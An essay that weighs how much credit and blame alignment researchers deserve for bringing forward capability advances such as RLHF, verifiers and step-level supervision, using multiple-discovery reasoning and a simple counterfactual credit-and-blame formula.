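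It also matters who the other discoverers were. Ngo has a good objection to the excuse that someone else would have built ChatGPT. The likeliest candidates were also alignment researchers, and they were telling themselves the same thing. If every member of a field can point to another who would have done the same work, each seems to have made no difference, even though the field as a whole made a large one. One reply to Christiano describes the opposite case, in which a company needed both of its founders. Each can claim credit for the whole company, so their claims add up to twice its value.

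Judging alignment research as a field therefore requires imagining all of it removed and asking who else would have done the same work. Habryka and Ngo think hardly anyone else would have been working on RLHF in 2022. For verifiers, *Generate & Rank* and the work of Facebook's translation group would both have remained, since neither was alignment research, so the argument that someone else would have done the work is stronger for verifiers than for RLHF.

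The obvious reply is that the idea had been available for decades without producing any general improvement in reasoning. If it had been easy to make it work, someone should have done so in 2005. On this view, the people who did deserve most of the credit, both for making it work and for doing so in 2021 rather than 2025.

This reply is right that demonstration counts, but a simpler explanation for the long delay is that there was no generator worth reranking until about 2020. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100 samples contain a right answer only 1% of the time, and even a perfect verifier can't help with the other 99%. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and the verifier paper followed within a year and a half. The relevant delay is that year and a half, when several groups were already building similar systems, rather than the three decades since the first N-best lists.

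However, the argument from multiple discovery takes GPT-3 as given, and safety researchers may have brought GPT-3 forward. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and argued, among other things, that better safety research needed more capable models. Christiano himself thinks the best case against safety researchers is that they helped to train large language models, not that they developed RLHF. If they did bring GPT-3 forward, they also brought forward everything that needed a model like it, including verifiers. The argument from multiple discovery can't show that this larger contribution was small.

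### What alignment researchers can still claim

Three later contributions have a better claim to be alignment research's own.

The first is the use of human preferences for open-ended tasks. Much of the technique is older. Parsing researchers had already written down the pairwise loss that reward models use, and developers of quality estimation had used human judgments of translations since 2004. Alignment researchers added evidence that a practical amount of human feedback is enough to train a system. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical. He had considered starting with simulated feedback, which would have been easier, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people from the start. He had hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018, but the team finished its first in 2019. Alignment researchers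 deserve credit for this demonstration, and a fairly large amount if Habryka is right about ChatGPT.

Step-level supervision has the best claim to being new, since the older systems had no labels for sound reasoning. The safety argument for it came from people concerned with alignment, and OpenAI released its labels publicly. The case for credit is weaker when it comes to benefits. The accuracy gains are well documented, but the safety gain has been argued for and not demonstrated, and reasoning models like R1-Zero learned from final answers instead of step labels.

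The measurement of overoptimisation is an intermediate case. Translation researchers already knew that harder selection could make outputs worse. Gao and colleagues added a formula for the decline, using a large reward model in place of people to keep the study affordable. About seven months later, Lightman and colleagues used a similar arrangement to compare kinds of supervision, and they point out the resemblance, so the contribution has at least one documented use in later work. It also helps anyone who wants better outputs decide how many samples to draw. In an earlier post, *Defining alignment research*, Ngo accepted that a lot of research inevitably serves both purposes.

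### Credit and blame

Most arguments about replaceability come down to time. If other people would have produced the same thing t months later, then alignment researchers caused t months of having it early. Suppose that each of those months brings a benefit b and does a harm h. Then

credit = t × b

blame = t × h

The older work, the concurrent groups and the simplicity of voting are all reasons to think that t is small for verifiers. They reduce both quantities by the same factor. For example, b = 3 and h = 2 give the following results.

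| Months brought forward | Credit | Blame | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 72 | 48 | +24 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller t brings the net effect closer to zero but can't change its sign. Someone who thinks verifiers did more harm than good would set h above b, and the same history would only reduce the net harm.

An alignment researcher can't consistently claim that verifiers were an important achievement and also that they did no harm because others were about to build them. One commenter on Ngo's essay calls this argument "accounting fraud", because it treats the good effects as the researcher's own doing and the bad ones as inevitable. Another answers that "counterfactual accounting cuts both ways". Critics are also inconsistent if they call verifiers a reckless acceleration while dismissing them as a copy of 1990s speech recognition.

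A commenter raised a version of this objection with Christiano in 2023, arguing that his work had no net effect if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. His position is consistent because he thinks b is larger than h. He expected early RLHF to let researchers start sooner on harder alignment problems, and he thought that bringing a product like ChatGPT forward by a week did little damage. But he also conceded that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3, so researchers could have waited. That lowers b without changing h. The history of reranking bears only on t, so it doesn't help here.

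The symmetry holds only when others would have built the same thing, and alignment researchers may have changed what got built. Suppose that without them developers would have trained scorers on final answers alone, and that step-level supervision is safer. Then alignment researchers deserve credit for the difference in safety, even if scorers of some kind would have arrived just as early without them. They also deserve any blame for the difference in capability. In their experiments, Lightman and colleagues measured that difference as extra accuracy, which they describe as a negative alignment tax.
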